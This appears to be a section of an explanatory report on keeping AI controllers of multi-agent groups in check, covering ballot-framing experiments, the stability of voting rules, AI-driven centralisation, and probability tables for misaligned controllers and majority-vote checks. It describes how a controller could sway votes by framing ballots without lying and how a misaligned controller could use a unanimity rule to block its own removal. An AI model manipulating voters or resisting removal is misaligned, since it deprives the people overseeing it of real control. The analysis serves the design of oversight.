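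Rules that the agents write themselves could constrain a controller through catch limits and automatic fines. But the program that checks and runs those rules then becomes a kind of controller, and so does whoever describes each rule to the voters.

### What the voters saw

Rehm's most useful result for this problem comes from an experiment on those descriptions, in which he took one real law that could expel an agent and varied when the expulsion would happen and what the ballot showed.

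| What the preview showed | Votes in favour |
|---|---|
| A named agent will be expelled now | 8% |
| One unnamed agent will be expelled now | 15% |
| A named agent will be expelled later | 33% |
| No effects, because the expulsion comes later | 55% |

Most voters noticed the danger. In the last case, two thirds of them mentioned the expulsion in their written reasons. When they saw the full program instead of a one-sentence summary, 80% mentioned it, but they still approved the delayed expulsion more often than the immediate one (35% versus 4%).

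A controller that designs the ballot could therefore change the result without saying anything false. Instructions also affected votes in a related test under fatal scarcity, where agents voted for their own expulsion 91% of the time after a sentence about duty to the community and 2.5% of the time after one about self-interest. Even if all the facts are published, a vote is not a reliable check if the controller decides how to present them.

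This could also help a group remove a bad leader. If voters dislike expelling a named agent immediately, they may be more willing to pass a general rule in advance, such as one that removes any leader who exceeds the catch limit. Rehm's votes concerned ordinary members, so it is a guess that this would work for leaders.

### Voting rules that survive a vote

A limit on a controller is of little use if the controller can get it repealed. Gafni (2025), in *Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions*, asks which voting rules would survive a vote to replace them when that vote is held under the existing rule. Each voter prefers whichever rule makes future decisions go her way more often.

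Suppose three people decide by majority, and each is equally likely to favour or oppose any future proposal. Each gets her way three quarters of the time. Now someone suggests passing any proposal that person 1 or person 2 supports. Each of those two would still get her way three quarters of the time, so neither has a reason to object. If both vote for the change, it passes, and person 3 gets her way only half the time.

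Gafni proves that if indifferent voters may vote for change like this, dictatorship is the only stable rule among those where extra support never defeats a proposal and a unanimous group always gets its way. If indifferent voters keep the existing rule instead, majority voting among three people survives whatever the voters expect about future decisions. So does a rule that gives one person a veto but under which she still needs at least one other person's support. If voters' expectations are favourable, almost any sensible rule can survive.

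Voters who think further ahead may also reject a change that looks attractive now but would lead to something worse. In Gafni's calculations for four and five voters, this foresight made additional rules stable, including some that served the group better.

The group can also use a stricter rule for changing the constitution than for everyday decisions. For example, majority voting among an odd number of people stays in place if changing it requires unanimity. But Gafni warns that control over budgets, appointments and emergencies can make this protection meaningless in practice. Unanimity would also let a misaligned controller with a vote block its own removal. A dictatorship is the hardest rule to vote out, so stability is useful only if the rule is worth keeping.

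### One controller or several?

Groups may find it hard to keep several independent controllers if one is more efficient. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that powerful AI favours central control in two ways: it turns local know-how into data that a headquarters can collect, and it lets the headquarters process far more of that data. In their model, a firm has N similar local units, and headquarters can process information about K of them. Coordination multiplies the value of a manager's effort by λ, and α is the share of the uncoordinated value that the manager could obtain alone. Central ownership is certain to be better if

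λ > (N/K) × [1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)].

With 100 cafés and α = 0.5, λ has to exceed about 15 if headquarters can handle ten cafés, but only 1.5 if it can handle all of them.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig point to retailers such as Walmart, where headquarters took over decisions that store managers used to make. Much of this happened before modern AI, so it is better evidence of what information technology can do than of what AI will do. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also list forces that work against centralisation, including communication delays, rare situations with little data, and laws that require human decisions. In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, Goldfarb agrees that they are right to raise the possibility that AI will centralise power.

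The argument is plausible as a prediction about efficiency, but it does not show that central control is safe, because the model's headquarters has no aim that conflicts with the firm's total output. If anything, it suggests that groups will have to protect independent controllers deliberately, since competition will favour merging them.

Whether several controllers are safer than one depends on how they share power. The next table assumes that each controller has a 10% chance of being misaligned, independently of the others. It also shows how much of the coordination gain remains if the controllers divide Pigou's drivers equally and each aligned controller minimises only its own drivers' delay.

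| Controllers | Coordination gain kept if all are aligned | Chance that at least one is misaligned | Chance that all are misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 89% | 19% | 1% |
| 3 | 75% | 27% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 33% | 65% | Almost zero |

Dividing control between two controllers loses little of the gain from centralisation, because each still takes half of the drivers into account. Dividing it among ten loses most of it. Dividing control makes a catastrophe more likely if any one controller could cause it alone, for example by emptying a shared lake. It makes a catastrophe less likely if each controller can damage only its own part, or if the others can stop it in time.

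Three controllers could instead vote on one joint plan for everybody. If any two can approve it, a harmful plan can pass only if at least two controllers are misaligned, which has a 2.8% chance of happening. This avoids the loss from dividing the drivers, but all three controllers must examine every plan, which takes more time and computing.

The 2.8% figure holds only if the controllers fail independently. If all three are copies of one model with the same wrong aim, the chance is 10% again. Even three different models can approve the same harmful plan if they all rely on a report written by the controller that proposed it, so at least one of them needs its own access to the facts.
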